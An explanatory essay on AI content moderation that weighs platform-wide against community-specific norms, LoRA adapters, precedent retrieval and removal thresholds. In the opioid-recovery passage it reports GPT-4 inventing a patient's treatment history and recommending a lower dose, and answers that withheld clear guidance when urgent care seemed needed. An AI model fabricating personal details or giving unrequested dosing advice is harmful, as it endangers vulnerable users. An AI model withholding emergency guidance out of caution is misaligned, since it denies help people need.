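Fraser argues that no arena for public debate is culturally neutral, so a single arena for everyone would force many people to adopt another group's way of speaking. She thinks a society should have many arenas, including some where disadvantaged groups can talk among themselves. For instance, American feminists used their own journals, bookshops and conferences to develop terms such as "sexism" and "date rape", which they then brought into wider debate.

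This is a serious objection to a shared judge with one idea of civility. Classifiers that mistook African American English for abuse enforced something much like the manners Fraser describes. If a platform's majority, or the people whose writing dominates a model's training data, define "civil", everyone else has to write as they do.

The same reasoning applies inside a community. Suppose the regulars of a gaming forum are mostly men who regard sexist jokes as harmless teasing. Women who dislike the jokes leave or never join, and the remaining members can then truthfully say that nobody minds. A judge that matched this forum's moderators perfectly would help keep women out. Fraser accepts that some alternative arenas are "explicitly anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian", and that even well-meaning ones can exclude people informally.

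Deciding which group is dominant is difficult. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023) reports that by 1 July 2020 Reddit had removed references to "the majority" from its rule on hate. Majority status is a poor guide to dominance, since followers of one religion may be most of the people in one country, a persecuted minority in another and nearly everyone in a particular subreddit.

Fraser was also writing about political debate between unequal groups, so her argument has little bearing on whether a forum should allow posts without a source. It doesn't show that a platform will judge better than a community's moderators, either. Jurgens and colleagues suggest that platform administrators, policymakers, moderators and users work out solutions together. That would include people whom moderators might ignore, but it doesn't settle whose view prevails if they can't agree.

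### Which rules should be common?

The arguments for common and local standards are easier to reconcile if the choice is made separately for each rule. A reasonable test is who suffers if a community chooses badly. The more the harm falls on outsiders, or on members who can't easily leave, the stronger the case for a platform-wide rule.

| Kind of rule | Examples | Who decides | What a shared judge should do |
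|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Threats, publishing a home address | The platform | Apply the same standard everywhere |
| Minimum rule | Attacks on people for their race or sexuality | The platform sets the minimum, and a community may be stricter | Enforce the minimum and any stricter local limit |
| Free rule | Jokes, format, relevance, evidence | The community | Follow the community, even where its choice is unusual |

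Fixed rules should be the same everywhere, since every community should have the same protection against threats. Making minimum rules uniform does harm where it erases a community's stricter limit. Making free rules uniform has almost no benefit beyond saving moderators' time.

Wikipedia and its sister projects already have a minimum of this kind, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Universal Code of Conduct*. Each project can add rules that suit its culture but cannot fall below the common standard. Citi Newsroom reports that the projects previously had no universal standard of behaviour, and that harassment could mainly affect groups with few members there. Communities without a common owner sometimes agree on a minimum too. Muralidharan and colleagues describe how Mastodon servers accept a few basic norms, such as a ban on hate speech, as a condition of exchanging posts, and can cut off servers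 they object to.

How high a platform sets its minimum standard matters as much as whether it has one. Wikimedia's code treats name-calling as harassment, and even repeated sarcasm can count. That is sensible for people writing an encyclopedia together, but on Reddit the same rule would eliminate r/RoastMe, which exists for insults. A platform that set its minimum that high would make its communities more alike by policy, however well its model followed local rules.

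### A slur used by insiders

Jurgens and colleagues note that slurs can express camaraderie. The platform's minimum should therefore ban using slurs to attack people, but not ban the words themselves. Two lesbian forums that disagree about a reclaimed slur could then each set their own limit, but neither could allow anyone to abuse lesbians with it.

The exception for affectionate uses of a slur depends on how people in the group it names use the word, so bigots outside that group couldn't claim the exception by calling their own slurs affectionate, even if their whole forum approved. A more serious problem is that a model usually can't tell who is speaking. Human moderators struggle as well. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* describes how Meta removed an Instagram post showing homophobic slurs used against Arab LGBTQ people, and the Oversight Board overturned the decision.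 A moderator, human or AI, that can't tell an attack from a reclaimed use or a report of abuse should leave the decision to someone who can.

### Harsh criticism in a debate forum

Each community should be free to decide how bluntly its members may criticise one another's arguments. A debate forum could keep a comment such as "This is the laziest argument I've read all year, and your second premise is false" and remove vague praise, while a forum for nervous first-time writers could remove a similar comment.

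Fraser cites research on meetings in which men interrupted women more than women interrupted men, and also spoke for longer. A forum that rewards aggression may likewise favour people used to arguing that way and discourage others who have better arguments. But insisting on politeness favours people who can be cruel politely. Neither style is neutral, so the platform has little basis for imposing one, though moderators would be wise to ask people why they left.

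The freedom to be harsh should also extend only to people who agreed to it. Someone who posts an argument for criticism hasn't invited members to follow them into other forums or attack their sister. The platform's rules against harassment should cover both, whatever the debate forum's regulars think.

### A support group that bans medical advice

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. Their norms forbid prescriptive guidance, such as unrequested advice on doses. Many other forums would welcome such comments, but these communities have good reason for their local restriction, since a stranger's advice about tapering off a drug could be dangerous.

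The researchers had GPT-4 answer posts from these subreddits, then judged the answers with another language model that they had checked against human labels. About 35% of the answers broke the norm against prescriptive guidance. In one, GPT-4 invented a history of drug treatment and then recommended a lower dose. The study tested an old model on writing answers, not judging them, so it doesn't show how often a shared judge would miss such advice. But the results show how far a model's replies can be from what a community considers helpful.

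Following the norm too rigidly also caused problems. Clinical experts on the team found answers that avoided clear guidance even when the person seemed to need urgent medical care. A judge could make the same mistake by removing "call an ambulance now" under a rule against medical advice. The platform might therefore need a minimum standard for what every community must allow, as well as for what it must remove, so that no community's rule could block advice to get emergency help.

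### Why matching moderators' labels is not enough

The medical example shows a problem with scoring a judge only by how often it matches recorded decisions. If a moderator had once removed the message about the ambulance by mistake, a judge that kept it would lose a point. Huang argues that such tests miss the main purpose of moderation, which is what he calls legitimacy, or using power over people's speech in a way that they have good reason to accept.

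Huang notes that moderators often disagree about the correct answer, as do judges with far more time and training. Of 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years, 26 had at least one dissent and seven split five to four. A platform that wanted perfect accuracy would have to impose one standard on everyone, which Huang thinks would suppress reasonable differences in values.

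This objection is weaker against a test that uses each community's own labels, because such a test rewards a judge for making different decisions in different communities. It still applies within a community whose moderators disagree. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* recommends that evaluations state whose labels define the right answer, which would at least show readers whose judgment a high score reflects.

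Huang adds that even a judge that was right 99.99% of the time would be troubling if most of its mistakes affected LGBTQ people or racial minorities. The same concern applies to a judge that copies the gaming forum's moderators, because excluding women would be correct according to their labels.

Huang proposes different tests for easy and hard cases. Easy cases have clear answers, so people want decisions that are correct, fast and open to scrutiny. A case may be hard because the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or following the rule's wording would defeat its purpose. For example, Facebook once removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the company's detailed rules, but reversed it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with human rights law. Huang argues that people in hard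 cases need a reasoned explanation and a chance to take part in the decision.

A decision can still do harm even if it comes with good reasons and a fair hearing, and a model can write a convincing explanation for a bad decision. Huang acknowledges this risk and wants models to assist human moderators in hard cases, not replace them. Neumann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because a model can't take responsibility for what it does.

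Huang suggests having a model and a human judge the same post and treating a disagreement as a sign that the case is probably hard. This method could mislead a platform about local norms. If a shared model kept a joke that r/AskHistorians' moderators had removed, the case would look hard, although any regular there could have decided it at once.

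## Can each community have its own version of the model?

A community's written rules may leave out much of the standard its moderators apply, but their past decisions reflect a good deal of it. For instance, a model trained on r/AskReddit's removals could learn the subreddit's unwritten ban on citing Wikipedia in arguments. The most direct approach is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each community's decisions, but storage alone makes that impractical. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 100,000 copies would need 1,400 TB. Adapters store only the changes each community needs, which can take about 400 times less space.

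### How an adapter changes a model

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a widely used kind of adapter. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights that it multiplies by the numbers representing a text. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in every table. LoRA leaves each table W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

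W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The constant α sets how strongly the correction counts.

With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and each entry in the correction is a number from the column times a number from the row. For example, the column (1, 2, 0) and the row (3, 0, 1) produce a correction with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but takes more space.

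The saving is much greater for large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. An adapter that corrects 128 such matrices (say, four in each of 32 layers) has about 16.8 million weights and takes up about 34 MB at 16 bits per weight. Adapters for 100,000 communities would need about 3.4 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

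Hu and colleagues found that such a restricted correction usually works well. Their explanation is that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model itself. On eight standard language tasks, the model RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million weights, and 88.9 with full fine-tuning, which trained 355 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they made adapters of 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

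### Running thousands of adapters at once

A platform also has to run the adapters quickly. Comments arrive from thousands of communities in no particular order, and the processors that run language models (GPUs) are efficient only when they handle many requests together. Hu and colleagues suggested adding the correction to W in advance, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. But the model then serves only one community at a time, and comments from other communities have to wait while the software swaps corrections.

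Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, got round this by keeping the two calculations apart. If x stands for the numbers representing a comment, the output is:

x × W + x × (the community's correction)

The shared model takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for every community, so the GPU runs it on all the waiting comments at once. Each comment also goes through its own community's adapter, which takes little computation. The system keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs.

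On one GPU, S-LoRA ran a 7-billion-weight model at 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%. A system that kept a full copy of the model for each adapter could fit fewer than five copies. Past about 100 adapters, adding more barely slowed S-LoRA down, because each batch can include requests from only a limited number of communities. The remaining limit was main memory. The largest machine in the tests had 670 GB, enough for roughly 20,000 adapters of 34 MB, so 100,000 would need about five such machines, or a system that fetched rarely used adapters from disk.

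These tests, from 2023, involved writing replies of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a moderation verdict can be a single word. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) treats serving many uses from one base model as the setting where LoRA's advantage is clearest. A company of Reddit's size could therefore afford an adapter for every community, though it is less certain that the adapters would work well.

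### Do adapters judge better than prompts?

Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, compared the two approaches on 150,000 comments from 15 popular subreddits. Half were comments removed in 2016 and 2017, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected, and half had stayed up. For each subreddit, the researchers trained rank-16 adapters for three small models, each with fewer than 15 billion weights, on 8,000 comments and tested them on another 2,000. They compared the results with those of three larger models that had no extra training, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Command R+. Each model's input was the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's rules.

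On average, the adapted small models were 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the prompted large ones, and their recall was 25.7 points higher. The table compares GPT-4o with the best small model, Mistral NeMo, in six of the subreddits. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Subreddit | GPT-4o: accuracy | Adapted Mistral: accuracy | GPT-4o: recall | Adapted Mistral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
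| r/movies | 80% | 83% | 66% | 78% |
| r/politics | 74% | 79% | 67% | 74% |
| r/AskReddit | 60% | 65% | 42% | 59% |
| r/AskHistorians | 59% | 77% | 25% | 77% |
| r/askscience | 54% | 75% | 13% | 76% |
| r/anime | 53% | 74% | 23% | 80% |
| Average of all 15 | 66% | 78% | 45% | 78% |

The adapters helped least in r/movies, where GPT-4o already did well, and most in forums such as r/anime and r/askscience, where GPT-4o missed most of what moderators removed. This is the pattern to hope for if adapters are to keep communities' norms from becoming alike. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4o was far too lenient in the strict forums, and training adapters on those forums' own removals corrected most of this.

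Zhan and colleagues report that the large models kept an advantage of about 8 points in precision. Nearly all of that advantage comes from Command R+. Its flags were right 86% of the time, but it caught only 23% of the removals. Adapted Mistral's precision was 78%, about the same as GPT-4o's 76%.

Although the two models were equally precise on an even mix of removed and kept comments, the adapted model flagged many more comments overall, including more innocent ones. It flagged about 22% of the comments that moderators had kept, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. In a forum with 1,000 comments, of which moderators would remove 50, adapted Mistral would catch about 39 violations and raise about 210 false flags. GPT-4o would catch 22 and raise about 125. At those rates, neither model should remove comments unsupervised, and volunteers would have more flagged comments to review with adapted Mistral.

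A community could reduce the false flags by flagging only the comments that the adapted model scores as worst. How well that works depends on the model's ranking of comments, which researchers often measure by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random removed comment as worse than a random kept one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, with 5% of comments removed as on the real site, adapted Mistral averaged 0.79 and GPT-4o 0.69, so the adapter had learned more than just to flag many comments.

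Zhan and colleagues also examined the models' mistakes in r/changemyview, where members award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them. The adapted models were too likely to remove short comments. One removed "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a comment of more than 300 words, while all three large models left it up. The adapted models also flagged joking uses of the delta that moderators had kept. Zhan and colleagues think the models were right and the moderators had overlooked these comments, because a rule forbade misusing deltas and moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. But the large models caught violations in arguments about war, politics and gender that the adapted models missed.

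The prompted models in this study are old, and current ones would presumably do better, though not at applying unwritten norms.

### Borrowing another community's adapter

A new forum has no past removals to train on, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether one community could use another's adapter. The figures below are accuracies, and those in the first two columns are averages across the three small models.

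| Subreddit judged | Its own adapter | Average borrowed adapter | Best borrowed adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| r/IAmA | 78% | 64% | 75% |
| r/askscience | 72% | 58% | 65% |

A typical borrowed adapter was 14 or 15 points less accurate than the community's own. Part of that gap may come from the prompt, which gave a borrowed adapter the rules of the forum it was trained on. But the size of the gap suggests that the adapters had learned something specific to their own communities, not only what Reddit's moderators dislike in general.

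The best borrowed adapters did much better. Some made sense, such as those from r/science and r/history for r/askscience, but others would have been hard to guess. The best adapters for r/movies came from r/aww, which hosts pictures of cute animals, and r/nba, a basketball forum. Zhan and colleagues tested whether adapters worked better between forums with similar sizes, descriptions or rules. Of 135 correlations, four were statistically significant, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. A founder therefore couldn't choose a good adapter by comparing rulebooks and would first need some of the forum's own moderation decisions to test adapters on.

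Even a community with enough data of its own may not get a good adapter. For two of the three small models, adapters from ten other communities judged r/AskReddit's comments better than its own adapter did. Perhaps the forum's moderators were unusually inconsistent, or it covers too many subjects for 8,000 examples to show a pattern.

### Is it the training that helps, or the local training?

An adapter trained on one forum's removals learns both what moderators generally remove and what that forum's moderators remove in particular. If the general pattern accounts for most of the improvement, a platform could train one model on the decisions of all forums' moderators and get nearly the same accuracy, but with much less protection for unusual norms.

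*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared local and pooled training on a different task, predicting which comments a community's members would like. It used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, again from 2016 and 2017. Half had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the other half were below the 70th percentile. Votes are an imperfect proxy for a community's values, since early comments get more votes and people tend to vote as others have.

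| Model | What it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | Each community's own comments | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT | All 15 communities' comments together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights, with LoRA | Comments from the communities, with the conversation shown | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | No extra training, with the conversation shown | 0.62 |

Training clearly beat prompting, but local training beat pooled training by only 0.01. Both results need some care.

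The gap between 0.74 and 0.62 probably exaggerates the advantage of training. ModernBERT gave each comment a graded score, while GPT-4o answered only yes or no, which leaves many pairs of comments tied and tends to lower AUROC. The basic prompt also defined the target as the top 5% of comments, though half of the test comments were in that group. Read literally, that prompt would produce few yes answers, and with plain prompts the large models did miss more than 80% of the popular comments. Gemma is a fairer comparison because it also answered with a label, and it still led GPT-4o by 0.09.

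The wording of the question doesn't explain all of the large models' errors. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it had rejected short jokes, casual swearing and gaming in-jokes that members had loved. It seemed to apply the same standard in every community, favoring long, polite comments.

The pooled and local models differed by 0.01, but the pooled model learned from 15 times as many comments as each local one. The benefit of more data therefore nearly cancelled out the benefit of more relevant data. The researchers also trained all of ModernBERT's weights, so the comparison doesn't test adapters. *VASTU* can't be relied on for that test, because it describes training its LoRA models on community-specific data but also lists community-specific LoRA as future work.

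Even so, it is surprising that a pooled model did so well, because the communities liked quite different kinds of comments. In a simpler model that the researchers could inspect, supportive language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in advice forums, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Writing about oneself helped in advice forums and hurt in science forums. The pooled model probably handles these differences by inferring the forum from the comment's content. A comment about mortgages is likely to come from r/personalfinance, and the model can learn what people who discuss mortgages like.

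That method fails when the same jibe appears in two football forums, one that accepts jibes and one that doesn't. Ordinary tests contain few such comments, so a pooled model can score within 0.01 of the local models and still erase the differences between communities that matter most here.

Local training made much more difference for removals than for votes. In the study by Kim and colleagues, local models scored about 0.90 and the pooled model about 0.80. Removals might be more local because a small team decides them, whereas members vote in many forums and may carry their tastes from one to another. In r/fantasyfootball, a model trained on the forum's own removals had an F1 score of 0.82. ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given only the forum's name and 0.48 when also given the rules. For moderation, the study by Kim and colleagues is better evidence than *VASTU*, although its pooled model hadn't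 trained on every forum in the test.

### Committees of adapters

Several adapters might together serve a community that can't train its own. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such groups, one of seven adapters, each trained on a different subreddit, and one of five, each trained on a type of violation, such as incivility or spam. For each comment, the system estimated which adapters were most relevant and combined their decisions by majority or weighted vote. The researchers tested it on 30 subreddits not used in training.

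The best committee of community experts had an F1 score of 0.72, and the best committee of violation experts had 0.67. Both scored higher than a single model trained on the same seven subreddits pooled together, which got 0.656, and GPT-4o, which got 0.52.

But F1 doesn't count the innocent comments that a model correctly leaves alone. Half the comments in the main test were violations, so flagging every comment would have scored 0.67, as high as the violation experts. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the committees were too aggressive. They also report precision and recall for the versions based on the Llama model, which are enough to calculate the other rates.

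| Judge | Removed comments it caught | Kept comments it flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community experts (Llama) | 73% | About 43% | About 65% |
| Violation experts (Llama) | 80% | About 71% | About 55% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | About 8% | About 65% |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the community experts but made the opposite kind of mistake. The best committees used Mistral and were probably better than these experts. The committees outperformed the pooled model in a more realistic test, in which 5% of comments were violations. The committee's AUROC was highest in r/Overwatch, at 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the pooled model. It was lowest in r/hillaryclinton, at 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the pooled model.

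A committee of this kind would do little to keep communities different. In the test, its input didn't include the subreddit a comment came from, so the same comment in the same conversation would get the same verdict in all 30 subreddits. The system would therefore preserve none of the differences that a proper test of flattening would measure. A new forum that used it would in effect adopt a blend of seven older forums' habits. A possible solution is to tell the system where each comment came from and weight the experts by how well each had predicted that forum's own decisions, but the study didn't test this.

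Another compromise is to train one adapter for many communities and name the community in the prompt. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *RedditPersona*, using comments from 112 subreddits related to city life. Their models wrote comments rather than judging them, so the study bears on moderation only indirectly, but it gives an idea of how distinct communities remain when they share an adapter.

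The researchers trained the adapter on the ten largest communities and had it write replies as a member of each. A simple classifier then predicted from the replies which community the model had been imitating. It scored 0.26, compared with about 0.10 by chance, so the name in the prompt made some difference. No score is available for real comments, and real members of these communities may not write very differently either. When Ghaffari and colleagues grouped people by what they wrote about instead of by subreddit, the replies resembled real comments more closely, but the groups were harder to tell apart. If an adapter's communities are easy to recognise, it may be slightly exaggerating the differences between them.

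### How long would a community have to wait?

Each *SLM-Mod* adapter was trained on 8,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed. A forum whose moderators remove 20 comments a week would need 200 weeks, almost four years, to collect 4,000 removed comments. The 15 subreddits in that study now have between 2 million and 49 million subscribers, so the results are weak evidence of how well an adapter would work for a forum of 5,000 people.

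Fewer examples might be enough. Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma*, a tutorial on training classifiers with LoRA, cites research in which a few hundred examples produced very good results on a range of safety tasks. A forum with 20 removals a week would have 200 examples in ten weeks. But safety tasks mostly concern things like hate speech, which the base model can already recognize, so a few hundred examples may only need to set the threshold. Training it to allow a forum's jibes about missed trains but not about missed funerals could take many more, because few of the removals would involve either.

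*SLM-Mod* used the same number of examples for every community, so it didn't measure how quickly accuracy falls with less data. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the smallest training set had 2,600 comments and the median had almost 18,000. An experiment that trained one forum's adapter on 100, 500 and 2,000 examples would take little compute and be more useful to most moderators than another comparison among giant subreddits.

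If adapters need thousands of examples, they will mainly protect large communities. r/AskHistorians could keep its standard, but small forums would rely on the shared model or a committee trained on bigger forums, and they have the fewest volunteers to correct mistakes. So adapters could make enforcement more faithful to local norms in the communities that researchers study, but leave it much the same across most others.

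### What past removals teach

An adapter learns to predict what happened to a comment, which doesn't always reflect what moderators thought of it. Alipour and colleagues found that almost 40% of the comments in their moderation logs were there because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. When moderators remove an entire thread, they also remove harmless replies, and a model trained on those removals may learn that a subject is forbidden when only one argument about it had got out of hand.

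Bots took 44% of the actions in those logs. An adapter trained on both bots' and people's removals partly learns to imitate a keyword filter, including the mistakes that moderators never reversed. Moderators could leave out the bots' decisions, but the adapter would then have fewer examples to learn from.

If a gaming forum tolerates sexist jokes, an adapter trained on its moderators' decisions will learn to allow them too. Zhan and colleagues warn that moderators could also deliberately train a model to remove comments from particular people or factions. Auditing 100,000 adapters for such biases would be much harder than auditing one model that judges comments for every community.

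Norms also change. If a forum recently banned AI-generated content, an adapter trained on four years of removals would have learned mostly from decisions made before the ban. Samory and colleagues' model receives the current rules with each comment, so it can take account of a new rule without retraining. The adapters in *SLM-Mod* also received the rules, but they had learned from moderators' past decisions too, and nobody tested whether the rules or those decisions would have more influence after a rule changed.

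The published accuracies are probably too high because *SLM-Mod* and *VASTU* both drew their training and test comments from the same nine months, whereas an adapter in use would have to judge comments written after its training data. Some test comments may also have come from the same deleted conversations as the training comments. *MoMoE* and the study by Kim and colleagues used removals from the same collection, so the four studies agree partly because they share data. Training on comments from 2023 and testing on comments from 2024 would give a much better estimate of accuracy in use.

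Retraining the adapter regularly would keep it up to date, but once it removes comments by itself, the newest removals are mostly its own, and training on them teaches it to repeat its own decisions. A forum could avoid this by having moderators judge a random sample of comments, including ones the model would keep, without seeing the model's decisions. At two minutes for a careful decision, 500 comments would take about 17 hours, which a team of five could manage over a few weeks.

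### One base under every adapter

All the communities would still share a base model, however different their adapters. In Hu and colleagues' method, B starts as a table of zeros, so every adapted model is identical to the base at first and changes only as much as training on the examples changes it. When a comment resembles nothing in a forum's past, the verdict probably depends mostly on what the base model treats as acceptable. If the base misreads a dialect, training might correct the error for a forum where many people write in that dialect, but a forum where few do won't have enough examples. Researchers would have to measure the size of this effect, because the number of weights two systems share is a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

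Sharing a base also makes the base harder to replace. An adapter is a correction to one set of weights and generally won't work on a different model. Each time the platform adopted a better base, it would have to retrain every adapter and check the results with each community's moderators, or leave some communities on the old model.

Keeping an old model can make moderation more consistent. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average recall in their 15 subreddits fell from 56% to 45% between its May and August 2024 versions, although the subreddits' rules had not changed. They suggest that moderators use models with downloadable weights, which stay the same until someone decides to update them. A community with its own adapter and a fixed base model would have that stability. On Reddit, though, the company runs the model, so it would have to agree to keep running old versions for the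 subreddits that preferred them.

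## What can be done without training a model for each community?

An adapter may need thousands of a community's past decisions, but even a single one can help without any training. If the moderators of a football forum once kept a jibe about a missed train, software can show that decision to the shared model when someone posts a similar jibe. Moderators can also set how confident the model must be before it removes anything, choose between models, or decide the hard cases themselves.

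### Showing the model past decisions

Researchers call a past decision used this way a precedent, as lawyers do. To find precedents, the software turns each comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new comment arrives, the software looks up the closest past comments and adds them to the prompt, along with what moderators decided. Moderators don't have to write anything extra, and a decision they make today can affect the next verdict without the retraining an adapter would need.

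*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared precedents with written rules in three subreddits. For each comment, the researchers retrieved 15 past cases and asked a language model, one case at a time, whether the case was similar enough to apply. The decisions in the cases it picked determined the verdict. This was more accurate than giving the model the rules, by 32.9 percentage points in r/Games and 23.9 points in r/Coronavirus. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the gain of 10.6 points wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because the moderators there are lenient about ambiguous cases.

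Chen and Zhang also recruited 35 members of these subreddits to do the same task. In r/Games and r/Coronavirus, members were also more accurate with precedents than with rules, by 16.0 and 23.3 points, so the rules had left out information that even members needed. But this was true only when members had to follow the precedents. When they could read the same cases and decide freely, they did no better than with the rules, to within the margin of error. Adding precedents to a prompt doesn't bind the model to them either, and Chen and Zhang didn't test that version with a language model.

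*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* did test something like it, using two System One models, Jev and Laya, on *PluRule*'s pairs of violations and innocent comments. System One models read ordinary text, as language models do, but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. The clearest evidence on precedents comes from comparing two versions of the test. In both, the models received all the community's rules. In one, they also received the five most similar comments from the same community, with the decisions on them, but nothing from the discussion they were judging.

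In the six communities with the most cases, which included r/changemyview and r/excel, Jev named the right rule for 37.1% of violations without precedents and 62.3% with them. It passed about 68% of the innocent comments either way, so it hadn't simply become stricter. With precedents, Laya's share rose only from 1.6% to 5.4%, and it wrongly flagged more innocent comments, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. On a separate set of tweets, about a third of them offensive, adding five labelled examples raised the share that Laya called offensive from 34% to 74%. A platform therefore can't assume that precedents will help the model it uses.

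### Why small communities gain less

Across the whole *PluRule* test set, which includes many smaller communities, precedents raised Jev's share of correctly identified violations only from 35.3% to 43.9%. The study doesn't report this result by community size, but a shortage of relevant cases probably explains much of the difference. A forum with few past decisions may have none about the rule in question, in which case the software retrieves comments that are similar in some other way.

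The results for different kinds of rule support this explanation. The community's available past cases included a violation of the same rule for 58% of civility violations, but only 21% of relevance violations. With precedents, Jev's accuracy rose by less than two points on relevance rules and didn't rise at all on low-effort comments, though the test had only 33 relevance pairs and 21 low-effort pairs. On rules too unusual to fit any of the study's categories, accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, and past cases covered 70% of violations. Precedents can evidently help a model apply an unusual rule if moderators have enforced that rule before.

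A founder could fill some of the gaps by inventing a few cases for each rule and deciding them in advance. The football forum's founder, for example, might decide to allow a jibe about a missed goal but remove one about a member's dead father. None of these studies tested invented cases, but writing 20 would take an evening, while collecting enough removals to train an adapter would take years.

### What belongs in the library

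*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found much less benefit from precedents. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with a full written policy and 0.59 with examples of past decisions. Using examples cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, so examples could add less to it than to a subreddit's two-word rule.

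The models did worse when the examples were the past violations most similar to the post, because they flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. This may be because the examples included few acceptable posts. For each type of violation, the models received the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled, but they received only ten acceptable posts in total, all from organisations such as news outlets and universities. For a harmless joke, the models would have seen dozens of similar violations and no similar joke that moderators had allowed. Jev became more accurate when the System One study used the same collection but retrieved the five most similar posts, whether they were safe or not. Moderators rarely make a formal decision to keep an ordinary comment, so someone has to add such decisions to the library deliberately.

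Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, went further and decided each verdict by a vote among precedents. The researchers work at Xiaohongshu, the company that runs the Chinese social network RedNote. Their system summarises a post, finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and counts a case's vote only if the post is similar enough to it. The system requires a closer match for cases with subtle warning signs. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

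They tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, then added exceptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. Average recall fell from 84% to 83% with the case library, and from 77% to 66% with a fine-tuned model. The comparison seems to favor the library, because it received new labels for every affected case (about 8,000, if the changes were spread evenly), while the fine-tuned model had probably learned only the old ones. A volunteer team that changed a rule would have to find and relabel the affected cases itself.

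Lu and colleagues warn that a common label can win votes just because the library contains more examples of it, and that near-identical cases multiply a single mistake. Old decisions may also be wrong. Yao et al. (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, point out that Chen and Zhang took the recorded outcomes as given. They also cite evidence that language models rate a document as less relevant after seeing highly relevant ones. Similarly, a rude comment might look mild next to vicious ones from past cases.

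Despite these faults, precedents address flattening directly. Two football forums with the same rule would send the model different past cases about jibes, so the same jibe could get a different verdict in each. Precedents help against over-flagging only if the past decisions were fair. If moderators used to remove harmless comments in African American English, the software will retrieve those removals as examples to follow.

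### Choosing when the model may act

A community can also keep the model as it is and set its own threshold, the score above which the software removes a comment. Rules Hub already lets moderators try a rule on older posts. To choose the threshold, they could also build a test set of comments that several moderators have judged independently.

Suppose a forum's moderators think a wrong removal is three times as bad as a missed violation. If the model's score were an accurate probability, p, that a comment broke the rule, they could calculate the threshold for removal. The expected harm of removing the comment is 3 × (1 − p), and the expected harm of leaving it up is p. Removal is better when p is greater than 3 × (1 − p), which is when p is above 0.75.

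But scores often aren't accurate probabilities. Across the full *PluRule* test set, when Jev had precedents and its reported confidence was at least 0.8, it was right only 68% of the time. So the moderators should check what happens at different thresholds. In this invented example, the model scores 1,000 comments, of which 50 break the rule.

| Threshold | Violations removed | Harmless comments removed | Violations missed | Total cost |
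|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 30 | 8 | 3 × 30 + 8 = 98 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 9 | 16 | 3 × 9 + 16 = 43 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 3 × 2 + 30 = 36 |
| Rule switched off | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The best threshold here is 0.9. A forum that considered both kinds of mistake equally bad would choose 0.7, where the total would be 25. At 0.5 the tool does more harm than good by these moderators' standard. If no threshold brought the total below 50, they should switch off automatic removal for that rule. A platform should let every community do this, and after an update it shouldn't turn automatic removal back on for a rule until the community's moderators have seen new results.

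The moderators need to judge only the 72 comments that scored 0.5 or higher. At two minutes each, that would take less than two and a half hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 1,000. Compared with switching the rule off, a threshold subtracts one penalty point for each violation it removes and adds three for each harmless comment it removes. Comments that scored below 0.5 stay up at every threshold in the table, so they can't affect the choice. The team would learn nothing about the violations the model missed. With so few wrong removals, it should also check its choice on a second batch.

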